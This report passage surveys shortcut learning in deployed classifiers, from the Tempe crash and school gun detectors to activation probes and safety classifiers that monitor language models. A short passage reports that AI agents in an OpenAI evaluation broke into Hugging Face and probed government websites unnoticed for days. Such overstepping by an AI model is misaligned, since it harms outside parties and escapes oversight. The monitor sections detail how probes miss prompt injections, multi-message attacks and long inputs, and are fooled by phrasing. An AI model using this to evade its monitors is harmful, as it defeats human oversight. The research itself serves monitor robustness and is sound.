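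Waymo's May 2026 recall also involved a hazard that the cars had detected. On faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Late on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

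The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

The system had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Crosswalks often accompany pedestrians, and relying on that cue failed here as a shortcut would, but the NTSB described a limit in the system's design rather than a rule learned from training data. The changing labels might also have come from having too few training examples of people pushing bicycles, which would make the pedestrian an unseen subtype. The public findings do not show whether this was the cause. They do show that the system missed a hazard and that better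 classification alone would have left other faults in place, since the software discarded her path and delayed the brakes.

### Gun detectors in schools

Some American schools run software that searches their camera footage for visible guns. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school's software, made by Omnilert, raised no alarm for the gunman. School officials said he and his gun were not close enough to the cameras for the software to detect it, and Omnilert said the gun had not been visible to the system. The software did raise an alarm later, when police arrived with their weapons drawn.

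By this account, the failure lay outside the classifier. If no camera showed the gun clearly, the miss does not reveal which features the classifier relies on. The later alarm shows that the system was running and could recognise some guns, but weapons carried openly by officers are easier to detect. The district and the company both have a stake in the explanation for the miss, and outsiders would need the footage and the scores to check it.

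On 20 October 2025, another Omnilert system raised a false alarm about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old holding an empty bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The district's security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and contacted the school's police officer. Armed police handcuffed and searched Allen before they found the bag. Omnilert said the system had worked as intended, because its purpose was to pass possible threats to people for checking.

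This was a false alarm, so no hazard was missed. The classifier may have reacted to a dark, shiny object or to the position of Allen's hand, and either could be a spurious cue. But one error isn't enough to show which feature caused it, and a person might also mistake a crumpled bag for a gun in a blurred image.

The Baltimore County error became public because police pointed guns at a teenager. If the same cameras missed a real gun and nobody fired it, the miss would probably go unrecorded.

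### Counting the known cases

Set side by side, the cases with the best evidence of a shortcut are not the ones with the best evidence of harm:

| Case | In use? | Failure | How it came to light | Evidence of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | No | Weaker detection without a drain | A radiologist's audit | Strong |
| COVID-19 X-rays | No | Poor results at new hospitals | Tests by researchers | Strong |
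| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Yes | Many missed patients | Outside evaluations | Plausible, not isolated |
| Waymo and school buses | Yes | Cars passed stopped buses | Waymo's monitoring, a media report and bus cameras | None public; Waymo blames planning |
| Uber in Tempe | On trial | A pedestrian's death | The crash | None; a design limit |
| Antioch High School | Yes | No alarm for a gunman | The shooting | None; camera view blamed |
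| Kenwood High School | Yes | False alarm | The police response | Untested |

Part of this pattern comes from researchers' limited access to deployed systems. They can rerun a public classifier on thousands of X-rays and sort its mistakes by whether the patient had a drain, but they cannot run comparable tests on Waymo's software or a school's gun detector. The empty entries in the last column are therefore weak evidence that deployed systems are free of shortcuts, and the strong entries do not show how often deployed systems have them.

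None of the cases gives a usable rate for misses caused by shortcuts. In Austin, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 24 times, but calculating their miss rate would also require the number of times they met one. The district issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles over the same period, but that total is of little use for judging Waymo without its cars' share of the traffic. NHTSA may have better figures, but the manufacturer's count and the total are confidential in its November filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

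Cities also differ in how thoroughly they monitor for violations. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents around its buses, and other districts did not answer. Suppose that Waymo cars illegally passed 100 buses in each of two cities. If one city's bus cameras caught 90% of the passes and the other relied on parents who happened to be filming, the records might show 90 passes in the first city and 1 in the second, a gap due entirely to how each city detected them.

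## Classifiers that watch language models and AI agents

A company that runs a chatbot depends on a monitor to detect when it helps with a dangerous request, because there is usually no outside record like the footage a school bus's camera may capture of a car driving past. A monitor is a classifier that watches a system's inputs, outputs or actions in use and raises an alarm. Monitors also watch AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anyone can download many of these language models, so researchers can look for shortcuts in a monitor more directly than an outsider can in a driverless car.

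### How an activation probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises the lists using information from earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations. Developers typically build one in three steps:

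1. Run labelled requests, both harmful and harmless, through the language model and save the activations from one layer.
2. Decide which tokens the probe reads. Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, whose activations can carry information about everything before it. Others score every token and average the scores.
3. Fit a weight for each number by reducing the log loss, as with the two-input classifier at the crossing, except that there are now 4,096 inputs.

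The probe adds very little computation because the language model already computes its activations to write a reply. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation that a medium-sized language model needs to read the same text.

Activations also reflect a request's tone, layout and vocabulary. If every harmful request in the training set is a blunt command and every harmless one is a polite question, a probe can separate them by tone alone.

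### Passing uncertain requests to a second model

A prompted classifier is a language model that receives a request with written instructions and classifies the request as harmful or harmless. Developers do not have to train it on a small set of hazards, so it cannot pick up accidental cues from such a set. But running a second model of similar ability on every request could double the cost of the service.

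A cascade runs the language model, which takes more compute than the probe, only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. If the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, the system lets a request through at a score of 0.1 or below, raises an alarm at 0.9 or above, and sends everything in between to the language model.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, combined a probe with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When the probe passed about 8% of requests to Gemini, the cascade had a lower test error than either the probe or Gemini alone. A cheaper setting, at about a fiftieth of Gemini's cost, still had a lower error than Gemini. These estimates are very uncertain, and many of the error bars overlap.

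A cascade has the same weakness as a classifier that abstains when unsure. If a shortcut leads the first stage to give a harmful request a score of 0.02, the cascade never passes the request to the language model.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Developers often train and test these probes on a pool of public datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how well a probe works on a dataset from outside the pool. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include openly harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email.

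Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so anything that identifies one of these datasets, such as the layout of an email, also predicts the label. Like the orange vest, this cue comes from how people collected the data.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test sets both included prompts from every dataset. Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. AUC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. On three other language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points from the first test to the second.

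Results for individual datasets varied much more. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of the prompt injections in one held-out dataset but only 43% of the harmful requests in another, HarmBench. It falsely flagged 17% of ordinary office emails and 0.4% of a set of everyday instructions. A probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the same prompt injections.

To see what the probes relied on, Fomin trained versions that read the output of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Ahsan and colleagues used to locate the bandage cue. For each feature, he measured how much of its weight survived when a dataset was missing from training:

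retention = the lowest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with every dataset)

A feature with a retention of 1 keeps its full weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as dataset-dependent shortcuts. These made up 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) on Llama and 44% on the larger Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

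These features may not explain the fall in AUC. When Fomin removed the 14 Llama features, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. He does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A held-out dataset may also contain an unfamiliar kind of attack, in which case the probe could fail because it never saw that subtype in training, not because it learned a shortcut. Some of the fall may also come from combining scores on slightly different scales, because a separately trained probe scored each held-out dataset.

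Class balancing did not close the gap, which is unsurprising because the labels were already nearly balanced, with 47% of the prompts malicious. None of Fomin's seven repairs improved the overall result by more than 0.7 points. One repair removed the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one held-out set of injections but lowered it by 34 on another, which suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify an attack.

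### Phrasing and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether probes follow the wording of a request or its meaning. They trained each probe on harmless instructions and one of two collections of harmful questions, using at most 500 prompts from any collection. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections. Probes on larger language models did no better.

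These figures alone do not show that the probes learned a shortcut, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the threshold. A probe could rank most of the new harmful prompts above the harmless ones and still flag few of them.

Their next experiment changed the meaning and kept the phrasing. Another language model replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. It then rephrased the innocent versions without changing what they asked. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly, using HarmBench as the source of harmful prompts:

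| Language model | Original test | Innocent version, same phrasing | Innocent version, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The Llama probe raised a false alarm on 79% of the innocent prompts when they kept the original phrasing and on 2% when they were rephrased. This is good evidence that phrasing influenced the scores. However, the editing was imperfect, because the instructions to the editing model suggested similar-sounding replacements, which can produce slightly nonsensical prompts. The rephrased prompts may also have resembled the harmless training examples in style, because a language model wrote most of those too.

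Single words also affected the probes' results. The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

Wang and colleagues then asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful. The answers were right for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each collection, including the two harmful collections on which the probes had failed. The models could therefore identify harmful prompts that the probes missed. But the paper reports answers only for ordinary harmless prompts and openly harmful ones, so it's unclear whether asking directly would have avoided the probes' false alarms on innocent prompts with suspicious phrasing.

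Asking a model directly also works less well on other kinds of hazard. When Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge instructions hidden in outside material, it caught only 7% of them. Across four other wordings of the question, recall ranged from 11% to 93% and the false alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger effect of vocabulary. A probe's AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed telltale wording. Chance is 0.5, so the probe still responded strongly to something in the text, but in the wrong direction. In a small pilot, training on pairs of prompts that shared vocabulary but differed in intent made probes more reliable on similar pairs.

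### Keywords in trained safety classifiers

Classifiers that read the text itself can also learn such cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) studied six safeguard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts as safe or harmful. They looked most closely at WildGuard, whose training data are public and partly written by a language model. The safe examples in those data tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands.

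To find possible shortcuts, they calculated how strongly each word went with each label in the training data:

association = probability of the word and label together × log(probability of the label given the word ÷ overall probability of the label)

A word gets a high value if it is common and appears much more often under one label. Tasawong and colleagues took the 100 words most strongly associated with harm and made prompts by combining some of them at random. These prompts contained no request, so a classifier that relied on meaning should have labeled them safe. WildGuard and another safeguard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words increased, and flagged fewer prompts when the words were drawn from the whole vocabulary.

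Performance on six benchmarks partly followed the same pattern. WildGuard's precision was 98% on a benchmark whose safe prompts used a mix of words similar to WildGuard's training data, and 40% on one whose safe prompts contained more words associated with harm. Vocabulary may explain only some of this difference, because precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, and the second benchmark is designed to test for unnecessary refusals.

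Tasawong and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no retraining. It shuffles the words of a prompt, which removes most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracts part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. Correcting fully for words associated with harm raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words associated with safety lowered precision and raised recall. Moving the classifier's threshold would have similar effects, so these figures do not show that the correction made it better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones.

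### When synthetic training data carried over

McKenzie and colleagues had more success on new datasets. They trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They used training examples generated by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including doctors' notes, mental health conversations and records of a model using tools. The best probes, applied to Llama-3.3-70B, reached a mean AUC above 0.91.

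Some of this success probably comes from how they made the training set. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, the examples relied too heavily on particular words, so they had it first invent a wide range of situations, then write several requests for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a simple word-counting classifier and discarded examples that it could label from telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". Wang and colleagues, by contrast, trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful collection.

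The two studies do not directly test that explanation, because they used different language models, covered different hazards and reported different measures. McKenzie and colleagues' test was also easier than real use, because they discarded conversations for which GPT-4o's judgement was ambiguous or uncertain. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. People who checked a sample largely agreed with the labels, but the probe may have learned GPT-4o's particular idea of high stakes.

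The probe still relied partly on individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit", and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". At a false alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target setting (a test collection's development set) improved the probe considerably, and with more of them it outperformed the best prompted classifier. The synthetic examples remained useful even alongside 256 real ones. But for a rare hazard, an operator might wait years for 32 real examples.

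### Long inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained Google's probes for cyberattack requests on short inputs because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. They then tested the probes on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and most probes of an older design missed nearly every attack in them.

These probes fail because of how they combine tokens. If a probe averages its scores over 900,000 tokens and only 100 belong to the harmful request, those 100 get about 0.01% of the weight. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the weights must add up to 1, so many tokens with small weights can together outweigh the few in the harmful request.

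Kramár and colleagues tried taking the highest scores instead of an average. This caught nearly all the long attacks but raised more false alarms, since a long harmless input gives some token many chances to score highly by accident. Their preferred design averages the scores within each run of ten tokens, using attention weights, and takes the highest average. These are the error rates for some of the designs:

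| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Attacks spread over several messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Highest-scoring run of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
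| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The failure on long inputs is a case of distribution shift without a shortcut. The old probes could have learned the right feature and still missed the attacks, because averaging over a long input diluted the feature's signal.

The preferred probe still missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages, twice as many as Gemini did. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind, which may be part of the reason, but nobody has tested whether more examples would close the gap.

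The results also varied with the random seed, as D'Amour and colleagues found for other models trained on underspecified data. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data. For one design, the weighted test error was 7.6% for the typical version, 4.5% for the chosen version and 2.2% for the best version. The validation data contained no long inputs or multi-message conversations, which may be why Kramár and colleagues did not choose the best version.

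### Adding an instruction before the probe reads

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a language model may recognise harm that a probe misses when reading its activations. Asking the model about the request before the probe reads the activations might help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, an October 2026 study also from Zenity, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe then read the activations at the end of the instruction. The system discards the instruction before the model writes its reply, so the reply does not change.

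They tested the method on three language models, holding out each dataset in turn. To find out what mattered, they compared several instructions. One asked the model to classify the input as "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant. The table gives averages over nine datasets with malicious prompts. The recall figures are for a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Language model | AUC gain, "A or B" | AUC gain, "malicious or benign" | Recall, no instruction | Recall, "malicious or benign" |
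|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 points | 3.8 points | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2 points | 0.6 points | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.7 points | 3.2 points | 18% | 42% |

The meaningless labels improved AUC about as much as the meaningful ones, so merely asking for a classification seems to make the activations easier to separate. But naming the real labels helped more at the strict threshold, where recall on Llama with "A or B" was 8 points lower than with no instruction.

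David and Fomin found a likely reason for the gain on Gemma. Without an instruction, the direction of the difference between malicious and harmless prompts in the model's activations varied by dataset, so what a probe learned from some datasets was of limited use on another. Adding any text, even an irrelevant fact, made the directions nearly line up. On Llama, the directions were already similar without added text, so this does not explain Llama's gain.

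The averages also hide some failures. On one set of injections, the instruction reduced recall with Qwen from 15% to 0.5%, although AUC was still 0.90. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probes recognise harmfulness. They tested only single chat messages, so it is unclear whether the method helps with an agent's tool calls or long conversations.

### How common the harmful cases were

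The tests contained far more harmful requests than a monitor is likely to see in use:

| Study | Harmful share of the test data | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, threshold of 0.9 | 47% | 3.7% | 53% to 92%, by type of attack |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 50% | 1% | 43% |
| Kramár and colleagues, preferred probe | About 38% | 0.7% on ordinary short requests | 91% of short attacks |
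| David and Fomin, "malicious or benign" | About 44% | 1% | 35% to 51%, by language model |

Wang and colleagues mostly tested their probes on datasets that were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be much lower in use, where hazards are rare. With McKenzie and colleagues' recall and false alarm rate, 98% of alarms would be correct if half of all conversations were high-stakes, but only about 0.4% would be correct if 1 in 10,000 were.

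The base rate also affects the design of a cascade. McKenzie and colleagues passed the conversations with scores closest to the median to a language model, which made sense in a test where half the cases were high-stakes. If only 1 in 1,000 were high-stakes, the conversations near the median would nearly all be harmless, and an operator would have to pass on those in a band near the top of the scores instead. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by weighting errors, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as serious as a missed attack.

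### Events that came to light later

Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the monitoring probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Their published results come from test sets, however, so they do not show how many real attacks those probes have missed.

Some dangerous actions by AI agents went unrecognised for a time. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites during the summer, which OpenAI had only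 just disclosed.

No public account has tied these delays to a classifier shortcut. To show that a shortcut was responsible, investigators would first need a record showing that a monitor rated the agents' actions harmless at the time. They could then test the suspected cue as in the crossing case.

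## Do findings from image benchmarks hold for agents?

Most controlled experiments on shortcuts used still images or single pieces of text. In an agent, the classifier's output affects what the agent does and therefore what it sees next. Suppose the railway buys a driverless inspection trolley that has a front camera and must brake if anyone is lying on the rails. Its engineers know that a classifier trained on staged pictures can learn to rely on the orange vest, and they want to know whether the trolley will make the same mistake.

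The argument that it will needs four premises:

1. Image benchmarks measure reliance on shortcuts accurately.
2. Agent perception, the part of an acting system that turns images, screens or sensor data into a basis for its next action, learns in much the same way as the classifiers in those benchmarks.
3. Agents meet similar cues, and hazards are about as rare for them.
4. A recognition error leads to a comparable error in action.

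If any premise is false, the trolley could turn out safer than the benchmarks suggest, or more dangerous.

### What Waterbirds can measure

Waterbirds is a collection of images of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Its main advantage is that the researchers chose each background separately from the bird, so they know exactly which images contradict the background cue. But the collection has only one cue and two labels, and neither label is rare in the way a hazard is.

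A method that does well on Waterbirds may do badly on another benchmark. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies published in *Change is Hard* for many methods. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++. Across all the methods, a better score on one tended to go with a worse score on the other.

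Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because NICO++ has groups with no training examples for rebalancing methods to reweight or resample. Its worst group also seems so small that one more correct answer could move a method up several places in the ranking.

Bell and colleagues argue that a valid benchmark should meet three requirements. Ordinary training should produce different accuracies in different groups, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To compare the problems, they calculate how much harder the cue makes each task:

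K = log(probability of the worst group's correct labels under a reweighted classifier ÷ their probability under an ordinary classifier)

A high K means giving small groups more weight helps a lot, so the cue was probably a main cause of the errors. K was 2.39 for the celebrity photographs, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. As a check, Bell and colleagues put the birds in front of city and countryside scenes instead of water and land, and K was again 1.32.

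ImageNetBG, which tests classifiers on objects against changed backgrounds, failed all three requirements. Waterbirds met all three and tied for first on the third, though a near copy of it with city backgrounds may have improved its agreement with the other benchmarks.

The researchers suggest that developers calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. On five of eight datasets, choosing a method this way worked at least as well as choosing by average score. The gains were sometimes tiny. On photographs of household objects from around the world, worst-group accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The railway would need pictures of victims who weren't wearing vests to calculate K.

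Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that networks can rely on a background, but weak evidence about which repair would work best on the trolley.

### From ImageNet to practical images

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, and for years developers have judged new network designs by their accuracy on it. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six image collections that experts had assembled for practical purposes.

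Among the networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, an extra 10 points there went with the following gains, with every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

| Practical task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 |
| Wild animals on camera traps | 1.1 |
| Skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

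Better network designs had stopped raising scores on the eye disease task, even though it still left room for improvement. More varied training images, larger inputs and additional data all helped, and the winner of a public competition scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors, compared with 0.896 for the researchers' best network.

Fang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, which found consistent gains on image collections that, like ImageNet, came from the web. Progress on ImageNet may therefore carry over best to images from similar sources, which do not include a trolley's camera. However, the evidence is indirect because the study measured accuracy after retraining, not reliance on shortcuts, and its camera-trap test used the same locations as the training set.

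### Do vision-language models still rely on context?

Many newer agents process images with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. Developers train these models on very large, varied datasets without a fixed list of labels. Few accidental cues may stay reliable across so much data, and CLIP's much smaller gap between common and rare classes gives this idea some support.

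In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts that remain after such training. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 11,225 that GPT-4o answered wrongly. GPT-4o then helped pick out errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one example, someone holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the model answers that the weather is rainy.

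For each of these errors, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They retained a question only if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue. This left 124 questions, on which they tested 15 models in June 2025. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Original images with the cue | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
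|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

The first column exaggerates the problem. GPT-4o's score is low because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong, and other models trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes. The score for o3 on the generated images is more informative, since the researchers didn't use o3's answers to choose the questions. But the last column uses different questions, so some of the 35-point gap may come from a difference in difficulty. Comparing each generated image with a matching image without the cue would better isolate the cue's effect.

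Some of the 124 errors also fit the idea of a shortcut only loosely. Mistaking a mannequin for a person, for example, may just be a failure to detect a small difference.

Warning the models helped somewhat. Telling GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%, about what guessing would achieve. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with misleading cues raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues it had not trained on, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%.

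Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to attend to the whole scene. It may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong throughout its new training data but is usually right elsewhere. That would be a new shortcut and would explain the drop in performance on ordinary questions. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data gave a compromise, with scores of 64.8% on the unfamiliar cues and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

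In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) used real photographs instead of generated ones. They had GPT-4 list things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant, and used an object detector to find photographs with and without each cue. They asked each model whether the object was in the picture. For each object, they reported the cue with the largest effect.

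A revised version of the study includes Qwen3.5-9B, which dates from February 2026. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for three models on two photograph collections:

| Collection and model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| COCO, Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
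| COCO, GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, Qwen3.5 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

Without the cue, the models missed more objects, and with it they reported more objects that were not there. The newer Qwen model had smaller gaps than the older one on COCO and larger gaps on ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their figures to compare models directly, so we cannot tell from these results whether newer models rely less on context. Objects outside their usual surroundings may also be smaller or partly hidden, which would make them harder to recognise even for a model that used no shortcut.

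Prompting did not eliminate the gaps, even when the question named the most misleading cue. Simple classifiers that used only the vision encoder's output also had a gap of about 6 points. The encoder turns an image into numbers before the language model processes it, and instructions to the language model cannot restore information missing from the encoder's output.

These results matter for hazards because a hazard is often an ordinary object in an unusual place. Broadly pretrained models apparently still rely on context, as image classifiers do, although Qwen3.5 found 86% of the COCO objects without their most helpful cue. None of these scores comes from a large model released in 2026.

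### Cues and rarity in robot data

The trolley's training data may contain more accidental cues than a collection of web images. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in robot data, which usually come from a few laboratories, each with its own room, robot and camera positions. The paper studied 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. The images within each part varied far less than those in common vision datasets, and the parts hardly overlapped.

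A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Three policies trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, but all three tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues attribute the error to the policies responding to the surroundings instead of the instruction.

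They calculate how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the camera viewpoint, goes with the task. For two equally large sets of data with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the formula is:

strength of the link = 4 ÷ (variety + 4)

Variety is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks in each set. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, variety is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. If each set has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so variety is 8 and the link is 4 ÷ 12, or about 0.33.

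This formula can make variety look more protective than it is. In both examples, the viewpoint still identifies which set a recording came from, which rules out half of the tasks. The number falls only because more about the task remains uncertain. The viewpoint becomes less informative only if the sets overlap, for instance by sharing a task.

Variety did help in simulation, however. Xing and colleagues trained policies on two sets of recordings, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, then tested them with the viewpoints swapped. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced the policies' reliance on viewpoint. But giving every task its own viewpoint, which raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, created extra cues, and one policy's success rate after the swap dropped to zero.

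The researchers then tested π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real arm. They fine-tuned it with one object filmed from one camera and another object filmed from a second camera, then swapped the cameras:

| Fine-tuning data | Success after the swap | Shortcut score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 20% | 0.60 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 75% | 0 |
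| With artificial views from the other camera | 55% | 0.15 |

Pretraining did not prevent π0 from learning a shortcut during fine-tuning, but adding a few recordings that bridged the two sets removed it. The test was small, and some of the gain in success may have come simply from having more recordings. The railway could apply the same idea by staging both hazards and harmless scenes at every site, so that the label cannot be predicted from the site.

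None of these robot tasks involved a hazard, but driving data show label imbalance. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) examined DriveLM, a collection of questions about traffic scenes. In its multiple-choice questions about what the car will do next, about 79% of the correct answers were "going straight", so a model that always gave that answer would score over 70% without using the images. People lying in the road would be far rarer than turns, which makes the third premise plausible for driving, but the study does not test how well a model learns such a rare case.

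### What a second look can fix

The trolley has an advantage over a classifier that gets one picture, because it can take several as it approaches. Suppose it takes five, and the classifier detects 10% of victims without vests in any one picture. If each picture gave it an independent chance, it would detect:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

But if the classifier misses a man because of his dark coat, it will probably miss him in all five pictures, and recall will stay near 10%. The false alarm rate could still rise from 0.1% per picture to about 0.5% per set of five.

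Whether looking again helps therefore depends on what caused the miss. Motion blur may disappear in the next picture, and a distant figure will look larger from closer up. Moving the camera can change the background, which helps if the classifier relied on it, but not if the classifier relied on a victim's clothes, which stay the same. New angles can even cause errors, as they did for the robot arm that had learned to follow the viewpoint.

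An agent can also get better information by slowing down, turning on a lamp or moving its camera. If it did so only when the classifier was uncertain, it would miss the classifier's confident errors. The railway could instead make the trolley examine every stretch of track from two angles, though this would slow inspections.

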